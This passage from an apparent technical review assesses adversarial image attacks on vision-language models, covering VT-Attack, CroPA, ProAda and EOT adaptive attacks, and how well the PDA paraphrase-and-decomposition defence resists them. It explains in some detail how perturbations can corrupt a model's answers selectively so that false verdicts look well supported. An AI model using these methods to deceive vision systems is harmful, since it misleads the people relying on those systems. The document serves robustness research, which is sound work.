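| Attack | Short captions | General questions | Detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight random noise | 8.9% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| On the final output | 81.2% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
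| On the image–caption match | 85.1% | 28.9% | 63.5% |
| On the whole encoding (VT-Attack) | 91.4% | 71.5% | 82.8% |

All three attacks spoiled most of the short captions, but they had very different effects on the general questions. The attack on the final output did hardly more damage to those answers than random noise, so a cross-check would have had plenty of sound answers to compare with the bad caption. It also left most of the detailed descriptions intact, even though they cover the same scene as the short captions, so changing the form of the request was often enough to avoid the damage.

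VT-Attack removed most of this protection. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would give an error rate of about 50%, so it can't alone explain the 71.5% error rate on the general questions. Some of the questions may have been open-ended, or Otter may have answered "yes" to many questions about objects that weren't there.

Together, the results from Otter and InstructBLIP explain why the defence can look good in one experiment and poor in another. Cui and colleagues' attack and VT-Attack both work through the encoder alone, so limiting an attacker to the encoder does not in itself protect the model. The outcome depends on whether the attacker tries to change one property of the encoding or all of it.

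VT-Attack left one sign that a system might detect, which was higher perplexity. Perplexity rises when a model assigns lower probability to the words it produces. Wang and colleagues found that the attack raised it from 1.7 to 4.5 for LLaVA, but only from 2.4 to 3.0 for BLIP-2. A system could use this drop in confidence to abstain even when the answers agreed, though VT-Attack was not designed to keep confidence high.

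Attacks on the encoding can also steer a model towards a particular false scene. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) gives an example in which a VLM describes an altered image of a military tank as an ambulance. If the altered image's encoding is close enough to that of a real ambulance, the model could answer questions about wheels, windows and emergency lights in ways that all fit the false description, leaving no contradiction to detect.

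### One reply to every question

*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to make a model give the same reply whatever the user asks. The method, called the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), adjusts the image to produce a chosen reply while adjusting the model's representation of the prompts to make that reply less likely. The altered image then has to work with ordinary, unadjusted prompts. The table shows how often an open version of the Flamingo model replied exactly "unknown", with a budget of 16/255.

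| Attack built on | Image-specific questions | General questions | Classification | Captioning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 39% | 24% | 21% | 5% | 22% |
| Ten prompts | 86% | 67% | 64% | 31% | 62% |
| Ten prompts, with CroPA | 98% | 92% | 70% | 34% | 74% |

An attack prepared on one prompt failed to force the reply "unknown" on other prompts 78% of the time. Those replies may still have been wrong, because anything except that exact word counted as a failed attack. Going from one prompt to five helped the attacker most, and using more than ten added little. A long list of possible sub-questions is therefore not much of an obstacle to an attacker who can prepare on a small sample of prompts.

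Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, repeated the experiments and confirmed the main claims. They also tested the attack on LLaVA and strengthened it, partly by starting from an alteration that made the encoder's output resemble its output for a picture of the target text. This fits the other evidence that the shared encoder is a good place to attack.

In a decomposed system, though, "unknown" is easy to notice. If a VLM gives that reply for the noodle strands, the texture and the broth, an aggregator has no basis for a verdict and can abstain. The attacker has stopped the system from working but hasn't made it misidentify the dish. Other targets that Luo and colleagues tried, such as "metaphor", would be even stranger answers to a yes-or-no question.

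A forced "no" would be more dangerous, because the soup rule would accept it as a normal answer and reject every real rice noodle soup. Luo and colleagues chose "unknown" partly because VLMs rarely give it as an answer, so their main results don't measure this case. The success rate also varied with the chosen text, from 55% for "not sure" to 87% for "metaphor". Asking a question and its opposite could expose an image that makes the model answer "no" every time.

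### Choosing which answers to spoil

A more careful attacker might leave most answers unchanged. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this, ProAda, to protect privacy. It was meant to let people post photographs that VLMs would still describe, while replying "Unknown" to private questions, such as what name is on a driving licence.

The test used 200 images with BLIP-2 and a budget of 16/255. ProAda was built with only 20% of the private questions and 5% of the others, so most of the test questions were new to it. The first two rows of the table show attacks that targeted only private questions, with nothing to protect the answers to the rest.

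| Attack | Private questions answered "Unknown" | Other answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| CroPA | 91.3% | 55.3% |
| Several prompts, without CroPA's extra step | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| ProAda | 93.0% | 92.4% |

In the first two rows, attacking one group of questions also changed between 18% and 45% of the answers to unrelated questions, and the more powerful attack changed more. An answer counted as preserved only if it remained very similar to the original, so some of the changed answers may still have been correct.

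ProAda's result shows that an attacker can choose which answers to change while leaving over 90% of the others intact. The surviving answers can then help the attacker. Under the soup rule, someone passing wheat noodles off as rice noodles needs to change only the answer about texture, and the correct answers about the strands and broth would make the false verdict look well supported.

Bai and colleagues forced one fixed reply to all the private questions, so they didn't test that kind of deception, which requires different replies to different questions, such as "translucent" to one and "yes" to another. Their success rate ranged from 99.0% for the reply "0" to 35.5% for "metaphor". They also separated two broad groups of questions, whereas the sub-questions about a bowl of soup are closely related and may be harder to attack independently.

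### What the attacker needs to have

Most of the severe results depend on the attacker having access to the right encoder, but not necessarily to the rest of the VLM. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues prepared images on one version of BLIP-2 and gave them to InstructBLIP, which uses a similar encoder, InstructBLIP's score fell from 78.0 to 44.9. Images prepared on InstructBLIP itself gave the same score. Wang and colleagues found that one altered image could mislead several VLMs built on the same encoder, even though their connectors and language models differed.

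The attacks were much weaker on models with a different encoder. Images that Zhang, Xie and colleagues made with InstructBLIP lowered LLaVA's score from 78.3 to between 64 and 69, even with techniques intended to help the attack transfer. Bai and colleagues' ProAda images, made on BLIP-2, changed 54% of InstructBLIP's answers to private questions but only 10% of LLaVA's. CroPA's success rate was close to zero between models with very different designs, but that rate counts only exact replies, so it is a poor measure of smaller errors.

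Comparing sub-answers is therefore most promising against an attacker who prepares an image for one question and ignores the rest, or who has to use a substitute for the real encoder. Even then, some of the other answers are likely to be wrong. The comparison offers little protection against an attacker who has the encoder and tries to damage the whole encoding. That attacker doesn't need to know about the decomposer, the aggregator or the sub-questions. Many open VLMs use encoders that anyone can download, so this access is realistic.

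Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023, and the same attacks may spoil more or fewer of a newer model's answers. None of the attacks targeted a decomposed system as a whole.

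## How well does a full decomposition defence work against altered images?

Paraphrase–Decomposition–Aggregation (PDA) combines rewording, sub-questions and voting in one defence. Xu and colleagues tested it on question answering, classification and captioning. PDA changes only the text that goes into the VLM, so users can apply it to a closed commercial model without training or access to the model's weights.

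### How PDA answers a question

For question answering and classification, the full version has five steps:

1. A language model, called the helper here, produces five paraphrases of the question.
2. The helper splits each paraphrase into three sub-questions.
3. The VLM answers all 15 sub-questions from the image.
4. The helper turns each group of three sub-answers into one short answer.
5. The system returns the most common of the five short answers.

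In the main tests the helper was GPT-4.1-mini, which never received the image.

Under the paraphrase prompt, the helper swaps words and short phrases for synonyms, keeps the length and structure roughly the same, and leaves negations, quantities and names unchanged. Under the sub-question prompt, the helper must describe things instead of naming them, for example writing "long-necked animal" for "giraffe". It must also check important attributes with more than one question, ask questions that would expose inconsistent replies, and make every question independent of the others. Avoiding the original noun makes sense if the attack has stopped the model from recognising a giraffe by name, because the model may still report the long neck.

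The prompt's worked example, the rice noodle soup, lacks redundancy and breaks the rule about nouns, since three of its four sub-questions repeat "noodle" or "noodles". A helper that copied the example closely would lose both protections.

PDA summarises each group of sub-answers and then votes. In the earlier soup calculation, that order was less accurate than voting on each condition and then applying the rule. PDA can't easily vote first because it decomposes each of the five paraphrases separately, and the resulting sets of sub-questions may not match. The helper can partly compensate by discounting a sub-answer that conflicts with the others.

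Xu and colleagues modelled PDA on randomized smoothing, a defence that runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common output. They expect altered images to lie in narrow regions near the boundary between two answers, where a small change to the question's wording may restore the right answer. Randomized smoothing adds noise to the same input that the attacker alters, which makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the result. PDA has no such proof because it varies the question and leaves the altered image as it is.

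In captioning, the VLM first writes a short caption, and the helper extracts its main claims, such as the subject, the number of subjects and the scene. The helper then writes sub-questions to test those claims and corrects the caption if the replies contradict it. At this stage the helper also reads a more detailed caption, presumably from the VLM, so a perturbation can influence the sub-questions here.

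In one example, an attacked model described a black cat in a blue plastic bowl. In its answers to the sub-questions, the cat was black and white and the bowl was green. The corrected caption mentioned a black and white cat in a bowl but omitted the bowl's colour.

### Results under a standard attack

Xu and colleagues compared PDA with two methods that also vary the prompt and take a vote over the responses. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in the prompt, and SemanticSmooth paraphrases or summarises it. Both originally defended language models against prompts meant to elicit harmful output.

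The comparison also included TeCoA and FARE, which retrain CLIP's image encoder to resist perturbations. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, explain both methods. TeCoA uses labelled photographs. During training, PGD alters each photograph to do as much harm as possible, and the encoder learns to match the altered version to the right class name anyway. FARE, their own method, needs no labels and minimises this loss:

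$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here *φ*<sub>Org</sub> is the original encoder, *φ* is the new encoder being trained, and *z* is any version of the image *x* within the perturbation budget. The new encoder learns to give even the most harmful *z* nearly the same vectors that the original encoder gives the clean image. Because the vectors for clean images hardly change, the new encoder can replace the old one in LLaVA without further training. The retraining takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

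The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on clean images and on images altered by PGD with a budget of 2/255. Results for the first two tasks are accuracy percentages. The caption score, CLIPScore, measures how similar a caption is to a reference description.

| Defence | VQA-v2, clean | VQA-v2, attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
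| None | 86.2 | 44.5 | 62.5 | 24.8 | 0.858 | 0.753 |
| SmoothLLM (patch) | 86.4 | 45.4 | 63.2 | 26.1 | 0.843 | 0.741 |
| SemanticSmooth (summarise) | 84.6 | 45.6 | 61.0 | 28.9 | 0.851 | 0.750 |
| TeCoA | 78.7 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 56.9 | 0.811 | 0.783 |
| FARE | 82.8 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 51.1 | 0.835 | 0.806 |
| PDA | 87.1 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 0.860 | 0.774 |

On VQA-v2, PDA recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy that the attack removed, with no loss on clean images. It outperformed the trained defences largely because its accuracy on clean images was higher. The attack lowered PDA's accuracy by 11.7 points, compared with 9.8 for TeCoA and 12.5 for FARE.

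PDA did less well on captions, recovering about a fifth of the lost score while FARE recovered half. The rules for editing captions probably limited the gain, since they allow the helper to change a claim only when the VLM's replies clearly contradict it.

Results were similar for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B on VQA-v2, where PDA raised accuracy under attack from 59.3% to 78.7%, compared with 72.9% for FARE. On ImageNet-D, though, PDA scored 56.6%, below both TeCoA (61.1%) and FARE (62.5%).

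### The 50% line on ImageNet-D

The defence raises accuracy on ImageNet-D from 24.8% to 57.0%, but guessing should score about 50% because the test gives the model only two options. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, generated pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. They asked each VLM to choose between the right label and the wrong label that CLIP rated highest. Xu and colleagues' published example also offers two options, "t shirt" and "jeans".

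Undefended LLaVA scored 24.8% under attack, well below chance, because the attack pushed it towards the wrong option on most images. Random guessing between the two options would gain 25 of PDA's 32 points without using the image. With PDA, LLaVA was 26 points above chance on clean images and 7 points above it under attack, so it still lost most of its above-chance accuracy.

PDA also raised accuracy on clean ImageNet-D images, from 62.5% to 75.8%, so some of its higher score under attack may not reflect robustness. Xu and colleagues attribute the clean gain to cross-checking, which they think removes spurious answers. The gain may also come from how the dataset was made. Zhang, Pan and colleagues kept only images that four models had all misclassified, and three of those models were versions of CLIP, including the one that LLaVA-1.5 uses as its encoder. The wrong option in each question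 was also the wrong answer that CLIP ranked highest. Each question therefore contained a pair of words on which the encoder was known to fail, and almost any rewording would avoid that pair.

PDA's gain on clean images also depends on the baseline. Xu and colleagues measured 64.6% for LLaVA-1.5-13B without a defence, while Zhang, Pan and colleagues measured 72.0%. PDA's 79.8% is about 15 points above the first figure and 8 above the second.

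The two-option format also helps explain how PDA works. If five independent replies were each right 24.8% of the time, a majority of them would be right only about 10% of the time, so voting alone would have made the result worse. To reach 57.0% with five independent votes, each vote would have to be right about 54% of the time. The new questions must therefore have been less affected by the attack than the original question was, as one would expect if the attacker had optimised the image for the original wording.

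### How strong was the attack?

Schlarmann and colleagues also attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQA-v2 with a budget of 2/255, and their attack did far more damage. The ranges for TeCoA and FARE cover the versions trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

| Image encoder | Clean, Xu | Clean, Schlarmann | Attacked, Xu | Attacked, Schlarmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 86.2% | 74.5% | 44.5% | 2.9% |
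| TeCoA | 78.7% | 63.2–66.9% | 68.9% | 33.8–41.0% |
| FARE | 82.8% | 68.3–71.7% | 70.3% | 34.9–40.7% |

The clean scores differ by about 11 to 16 points, probably because the two groups used different questions or marked the answers differently. That gap is too small to account for the differences of 28 to 42 points under attack.

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked each image much more thoroughly. They ran 100 steps of APGD against several accepted answers in turn, set aside the images on which the model already failed, and attacked the rest again with more precise arithmetic. They then tried to steer the model towards particular wrong answers. In a separate experiment, they tried to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence. Attacks of 10,000 steps succeeded on every image, while attacks of 500 steps succeeded much less often. A model can therefore look robust under a short attack when a longer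 one would break it.

Xu and colleagues' tests with larger budgets point the same way.

| Budget | VQA-v2, no defence | VQA-v2, PDA | ImageNet-D, no defence | ImageNet-D, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 45% | 75% | 25% | 57% |
| 4/255 | 42% | 74% | 22% | 56% |
| 6/255 | 40% | 74% | 19% | 53% |
| 8/255 | 39% | 72% | 17% | 54% |

Quadrupling the perturbation budget lowered undefended accuracy on VQA-v2 by only six more points, whereas in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests a budget of 4/255 was enough to reduce it to zero. PDA's accuracy hardly changed as the budget grew, but the attack also did little more damage to the undefended model, so the table is weak evidence that PDA can withstand larger perturbations.

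The target of the attack also matters. The standard PGD attack tried to spoil the direct answer to the original question, and on Otter an attack of this kind did almost no harm to the answers to other questions. Xu and colleagues also ran attacks that accounted for PDA's paraphrases and sub-questions, and report only small further losses.

The comparison with TeCoA and FARE may also favour PDA. Both trained defences lost about 10 to 12 points on VQA-v2, which suggests that the attacker computed the perturbations on the retrained encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues found that images altered to attack LLaVA with ordinary CLIP did almost no harm to LLaVA with a retrained encoder. At 4/255, its captions scored no lower for those images than for clean ones. If the attacker did use the retrained encoder in the PDA experiment, the trained defences faced an attack aimed at them, whereas PDA faced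 one aimed at the undefended model.

### What the sub-questions add

Xu and colleagues designed three cheaper versions of PDA, and none of them uses decomposition:

- **PDA-RJV** (Reason–Judge–Vote) has the VLM answer five paraphrases and give a short reason each time. The helper judges each answer separately and may correct it, and the system takes a vote.
- **PDA-RDA** (Reason–Direct–Aggregate) also collects five answers with reasons, but the helper reads them all together and gives the final answer.
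- **PDA-PV** (Paraphrase–Vote) collects five answers without reasons and counts them.

PDA-PV rewords the options more freely than the others. A choice between a T-shirt and jeans may become a choice between "upper body wear" and "lower body wear", or between "chest area" and "leg area". The new wording changes the meaning, but the right option should stay the same. In Xu and colleagues' illustration, four of five rewordings recovered the T-shirt, and the one that failed offered "cotton shirt" and "denim jeans".

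The next table gives each version's accuracy under attack with four VLMs.

| Dataset | VLM | No defence | PDA-RJV | PDA-RDA | PDA-PV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | DeepSeek-VL | 59.0% | 63.8% | 63.4% | 61.6% |
| VQA-v2 | InternVL3 | 69.6% | 76.0% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| VQA-v2 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2% | 65.2% | 61.2% | 58.4% |
| VQA-v2 | Ovis2 | 88.0% | 87.4% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet-D | DeepSeek-VL | 46.4% | 53.4% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
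| ImageNet-D | InternVL3 | 25.8% | 39.4% | 34.0% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-D | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26.8% | 49.0% | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet-D | Ovis2 | 39.6% | 53.2% | 48.4% | 56.4% |

The table has no column for the full version, so we have to compare it with the main results to estimate what decomposition adds. On VQA-v2, the full version raised LLaVA's accuracy by 31 points, from 44.5% to 75.4%. The versions without decomposition raised it by 11 to 18 points from a slightly higher baseline, so sub-questions may add another 10 points or more. On ImageNet-D, PDA-PV scored 57.0% with five rewordings, the same as the full version with fifteen sub-questions.

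Comparing results across these tables is risky. The baselines differ by two or three points, and PDA-RJV with five paraphrases scores 49.0% for LLaVA on ImageNet-D in one table and 53.2% in another. Every figure in the variant table is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with 500 questions per test. At that size, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points. The gap on VQA-v2 is probably too large to be chance, but the full version also makes three times as many VLM calls and gives the helper more to do. A fair test would compare 15 answers to sub-questions with 15 answers to paraphrases, using the same images and helper.

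On VQA-v2, LLaVA's best improvement was 18 points, compared with 6 for InternVL3, 5 for DeepSeek-VL and 2 for Ovis2. Ovis2 had little room to improve because its undefended accuracy under attack was still 88.0%, and PDA-RJV lowered that accuracy slightly. On ImageNet-D, all three versions of the defence left InternVL3's accuracy well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Even the contribution of paraphrasing is hard to determine. SemanticSmooth took a vote over ten paraphrased prompts and raised LLaVA's accuracy on VQA-v2 by less than one point. Xu and colleagues suggest the gain was small because shallow synonym changes don't alter the model's interpretation of the prompt enough. But PDA also prompts for synonym and short-phrase substitutions. If Xu and colleagues are right, PDA-RJV's gain of 18 points comes more from the VLM's written reasons and the helper's judgement than from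 the rewording.

On ImageNet-D, LLaVA with PDA-RJV scored 49.2% with three paraphrases, 53.2% with five, 53.0% with seven and 52.2% with nine, so using more than five didn't help. Xu and colleagues attribute this to longer prompts and poorer paraphrases. Longer prompts can't explain the result for PDA-RJV if the helper judges each answer separately. Scores would also level off if the replies shared the same errors, or if each reply were right about half the time.

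Simpler ways of making the model think longer gave mixed results. The table compares them with full PDA under the standard attack.

| Method | VQA-v2 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45% | 25% |
| Self-consistency | 49% | 32% |
| Chain-of-thought (LLaVA-CoT) | 51% | 53% |
| PDA | 75% | 57% |

Self-consistency keeps the wording that the attack was built for. Chain-of-thought came within four points of PDA on ImageNet-D but was far behind on VQA-v2. Together with the variant results, this suggests that decomposition helps mainly, if at all, with varied questions about a scene, while asking differently seems to be enough for choosing between two labels.

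### How much does the helper contribute?

PDA uses a second model, which may be able to answer a question without seeing the image. Xu and colleagues compared four of these helper models, running each one with every VLM. These are the results on attacked VQA-v2 images, with undefended scores for reference.

| Helper | DeepSeek-VL | InternVL3 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ovis2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 69.6% | 47.2% | 88.0% |
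| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.2% | 70.2% | 61.4% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 63.4% | 70.8% | 60.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4% | 72.4% | 61.4% | 89.8% |

These results appear to come from PDA-RDA, which has no sub-questions. The ImageNet-D scores with GPT-4.1-mini as helper exactly match those that Xu and colleagues report elsewhere for PDA-RDA with five paraphrases. The comparison therefore shows how much a helper matters when it only reads and combines answers. In the full version, the helper also writes the sub-questions, so it has more opportunities to make mistakes.

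With Llama as the helper, Ovis2 lost 27 points and InternVL3 lost 11. The Ovis2 system had five mostly good answers, yet it returned a wrong one far more often than Ovis2 would have on its own.

The Llama row is also strangely uniform. The four VLMs scored between 47.2% and 88.0% without a defence, but all scored between 58.0% and 61.2% with Llama as the helper. Llama may have often ignored the VLM's replies and answered from general knowledge. If so, LLaVA's rise from 47.2% to 58.0% had little to do with recovering information from the image. Llama did use the replies on ImageNet-D, where its scores varied between VLMs and were the highest of any helper's for three of the four VLMs. Running each helper without replies would show how many VQA-v2 questions it can answer by guessing.

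The helper may also raise the score by reformatting answers. The aggregation prompt requires bare numbers, a plain "yes" or "no", no articles, and "crossing" rather than "crossing the street". These rules suit a test that compares short answers with a list of accepted ones. PDA hardly changed LLaVA's score on clean VQA-v2 images, so formatting made little difference there. It could matter more under attack if the perturbation made the VLM phrase a correct answer in an unexpected way.

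### Weaker attacks and closed models

Xu and colleagues also tested three black-box attacks: AttackVLM, AnyAttack and a transfer attack by Cui and colleagues. With no defence, accuracy fell to between 75% and 79% on VQA-v2 and between 56% and 61% on ImageNet-D. PDA raised these scores by two to five points.

The ImageNet-D results are odd, because PDA improved clean accuracy on that dataset by 13 points for the smaller LLaVA and 15 for the larger. A similar gain on lightly altered images would have given it a score of about 69% to 76%, but it scored between 61% and 64%. Either these weak attacks harmed PDA much more than they harmed the undefended model, or the clean gain doesn't carry over from one run to another.

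Xu and colleagues' transfer attacks from LLaVA to three closed models gave these results.

| Model | VQA-v2, no defence | VQA-v2, PDA | ImageNet-D, no defence | ImageNet-D, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 90% | 67% | 76% |
| Claude | 82% | 88% | 61% | 70% |
| Gemini | 76% | 86% | 67% | 72% |

PDA raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 5 to 10 points. This is useful evidence that the method works with models whose internals are hidden, but the table has no scores for clean images. The alterations may have done little damage to these models, since perturbations prepared on one encoder often transfer poorly to another. If so, PDA might have raised accuracy by a similar amount on clean images, through better formatting or a second opinion from the helper. Testing the same questions with the unaltered images would separate these effects from robustness.

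### The cost of fifteen answers

The full version took 15.5 seconds per image on ImageNet-D, versus 4.5 seconds without the defence. Xu and colleagues measured this with LLaVA-1.5-13B on one graphics card and DeepSeek-Chat as the helper. The call counts below come from their formulas, with five paraphrases and three sub-questions each.

| Version | VLM calls | Helper calls | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
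| No defence | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| PDA-PV | 5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| PDA-RDA | 5 | 2 | 6.0 |
| PDA-RJV | 5 | 6 | 10.5 |
| Full PDA | 15 | 22 | 15.5 |

The formulas may overstate the number of helper calls. The steps as described need only 11: one for the paraphrases, five to write sub-questions and five to summarise the replies.

Running time doesn't rise in proportion to the number of calls. If one VLM answer took 4.5 seconds, five in sequence would take more than 20, but PDA-PV took 5.5. Xu and colleagues may have run the calls at the same time, or most of the 4.5 seconds may be fixed overhead unrelated to answering. For someone who pays a commercial service by the call, the increase that matters is from one VLM call to fifteen, plus the helper.

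TeCoA and FARE add almost nothing to the time per image once the encoder has been retrained, but they require access to the model's weights. On two-option classification, PDA-PV is the obvious choice among the PDA versions because it matched the full method for LLaVA in about a third of the time. On VQA-v2, the user has to decide whether the full method's possible ten-point gain over PDA-RJV justifies three times as many VLM calls.

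### Other defences that need no training

All the results for PDA come from its developers, and there appears to be no independent replication yet. Most comparable defences act on the image. The training-free methods in Fu and Zhang's survey change the test image or its encoding, or adjust the image and text encodings together. PDA does not change the image or its encoding, so a user could combine it with one of these methods or with a retrained encoder. Xu and colleagues combined it with JPEG compression and found a small further gain.

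Some newer methods include their own cross-checks. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares CLIP's predictions across several views of an image and pushes the image's encoding away from similar wrong labels. In tests on 22 benchmarks, this improved robustness with little loss on clean images. These were classification tests, so they don't show how well the method would protect a VLM that answers open questions.

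Robust accuracy can also be misleadingly high. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports that a defence for CLIP sometimes made the model more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The proposed explanation is that the perturbation contains information about the correct class. When the attacked image is transformed in various ways, its encoding tends to shift in one direction, back towards that class. An attack that starts from the correct label and pushes the image away from it may leave this information in the image, though a different attack might not.

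Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) found in *ReACT-CLIP* that existing training-free defences for CLIP degrade sharply as attacks get stronger, which is another reason for caution about tests that use a mild attack. PDA works on the question rather than the image, so it may not follow this pattern, but an attack that leaves an undefended VLM with 44.5% accuracy is too mild to show whether it does.

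A system could reduce the computation PDA requires by using it only on suspicious images. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) takes this approach with a different defence. It first runs a check that needs little computation on transformed copies of the image, then calls a large language model to reconcile conflicting answers only when necessary, so most clean images skip the more demanding steps.

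## Would the protection hold against an attacker who knows the defence?

Xu and colleagues published PDA's prompts, so an attacker can predict the kinds of paraphrases and sub-questions the system will use, though not their exact wording on a given run. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at the whole defended system. Researchers judge defences by adaptive attacks because a deployed defence stays the same, while attackers can keep adjusting an image on their own copy of the system until the attack works.

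### Defences that only looked strong

PGD follows gradients, so it fails when the gradients are useless, even if many harmful perturbations exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how often such failures had made defences look stronger than they were. Of nine then-recent defences for image classifiers, seven relied on obscured gradients, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and one partly.

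Two of the causes they described apply to PDA. The first is operations that have no usable gradient, such as rounding. PDA passes information between models as text, which also blocks ordinary gradients. For such operations, Athalye and colleagues ran the real operation to compute the output and substituted a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The second cause is randomness, which PDA has in its paraphrases. The gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next, so they averaged over the random choices, a technique called expectation over transformations (EOT). Xu and colleagues didn't add these features to hide gradients, but the features make PDA as hard to test as if they had.

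Developers then began to include adaptive attacks in their papers, but many of those attacks were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively, and got past them all. They had to tailor each attack to the defence because no standard method worked on all of them.

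A defence can pass an EOT test and still fail against a stronger attack. Malik and colleagues recently protected the VLM LLaVA by adding random noise to each image, then attacked it with EOT, averaging the loss over many noisy copies. The noise still helped a great deal, but they report that the benefit doesn't extend to attackers with full knowledge of the system, and they recommend noise only as a black-box defence.

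### Expectation over transformations

For PDA, the attacker looks for a single perturbation that works across the paraphrases and sub-questions the system might generate:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{p,d}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{PDA}}(x+\delta;\,p,d),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here *p* is a random set of paraphrases, *d* is a random way of decomposing them, and the expectation is the average loss over both. Nobody can list every possible wording, so the attacker estimates the average from samples:

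1. Generate *K* sets of paraphrases and sub-questions.
2. Run the system on the current image with each set and calculate the loss.
3. Average the *K* gradients and use the result for one PGD step.
4. Generate new sets and repeat.

An attacker may do better by brightening a pixel for one set of questions but darkening it for another. Averaging over *K* sets cancels much of this conflict and keeps the changes that work against most versions of the question. The random error in the average is inversely proportional to the square root of *K*, so 16 sets give a quarter of the error of one.

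With ten samples per step, 100 steps and PDA's 15 sub-questions, the attacker has to run the VLM forwards and backwards 15,000 times for each image. This gives testers a strong incentive to use fewer steps or samples, so a paper needs to report both numbers. Xu and colleagues report neither for their EOT attacks.

The paper also doesn't explain how the attack got gradients through the text stages. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves every word of the VLM's sub-answers the same, so the final answer doesn't show which way to adjust the pixel. The default helper, GPT-4.1-mini, is also closed, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate its gradients. The attack must therefore have used some substitute for the full system.

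The obvious substitute is to attack only the VLM's replies to the sampled sub-questions, leaving out the helper and the vote. The attacker then needs a reference answer for each sub-question, but VQA-v2 supplies answers only to the original questions. Suppose the original question is "Is this rice noodle soup?", with the answer "yes", and a sub-question is "What noodle texture appears?" If the attack used "yes" as the reference for the sub-question, it would be suppressing a reply that the VLM would never have given. The attacker could instead use the VLM's answers to the sub-questions on the clean image. The choice of reference answers could greatly affect how much harm the attack does.

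### PDA's adaptive tests

Xu and colleagues ran three EOT attacks. One averaged over paraphrases, one over decompositions, and one over both. The gap in the table is PDA's accuracy minus the undefended model's, in percentage points.

| Attack | VQA-v2, no defence | VQA-v2, PDA | Gap | ImageNet-D, no defence | ImageNet-D, PDA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 45% | 75% | 30 | 25% | 57% | 32 |
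| EOT, paraphrases | 41% | 72% | 31 | 20% | 53% | 33 |
| EOT, decompositions | 40% | 70% | 30 | 23% | 55% | 32 |
| EOT, both | 42% | 74% | 32 | 21% | 54% | 33 |

The PDA paper concludes that the defence's gains don't come only from facing an attacker who ignored its random choices. The results show that PDA withstands these attacks, but three patterns suggest that the attacks were weak.

On VQA-v2, the attack that averaged over both sources of randomness did less damage than the other two. It was the only one designed for PDA as it actually runs, so it should have done at least about as well. It probably needed more samples or steps than it got, because it had more to average over. If these tests also used about 500 questions, the differences are within the margin of error and could also be due to chance. But in that case this attack is indistinguishable from plain PGD, which takes no account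 of PDA.

The EOT attacks also lowered the undefended model's accuracy more than plain PGD did, on both datasets and in all three versions. Plain PGD directly targeted the undefended model and the original question, so an attack built for other questions should not be much more effective there. The result suggests that plain PGD's search stopped well short of the most harmful perturbation.

An attack that exploited PDA's design should narrow PDA's lead over the undefended model, yet the lead stayed between 30 and 33 points throughout. PDA lost a few points under EOT, about as many as the undefended model did. The EOT attacks therefore look like slightly stronger general attacks, with no sign that they exploited a weakness specific to PDA.

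### How far should an undefended model fall?

One way to judge the strength of an attack is to run it on an undefended model. An attacker can calculate exact gradients for an undefended LLaVA, so accuracy should fall towards zero as the budget and the number of steps increase. Four research groups have published results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQA-v2. The newest are in *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026), which describes a defence that smooths and shifts the image.

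| Test | Attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | PGD, number of steps not given | 86.2% | 44.5% | 42% | 39% |
| Chen and colleagues | APGD, up to five runs of 100 steps | 76.4% | 36.3% | 30.3% | – |
| Malik and colleagues | APGD, one run of 100 steps | 75.5% | – | 28.4% | 26.3% |
| Malik and colleagues | APGD ensemble | 75.5% | – | – | 0% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | APGD ensemble with targeted attacks | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0% | – |

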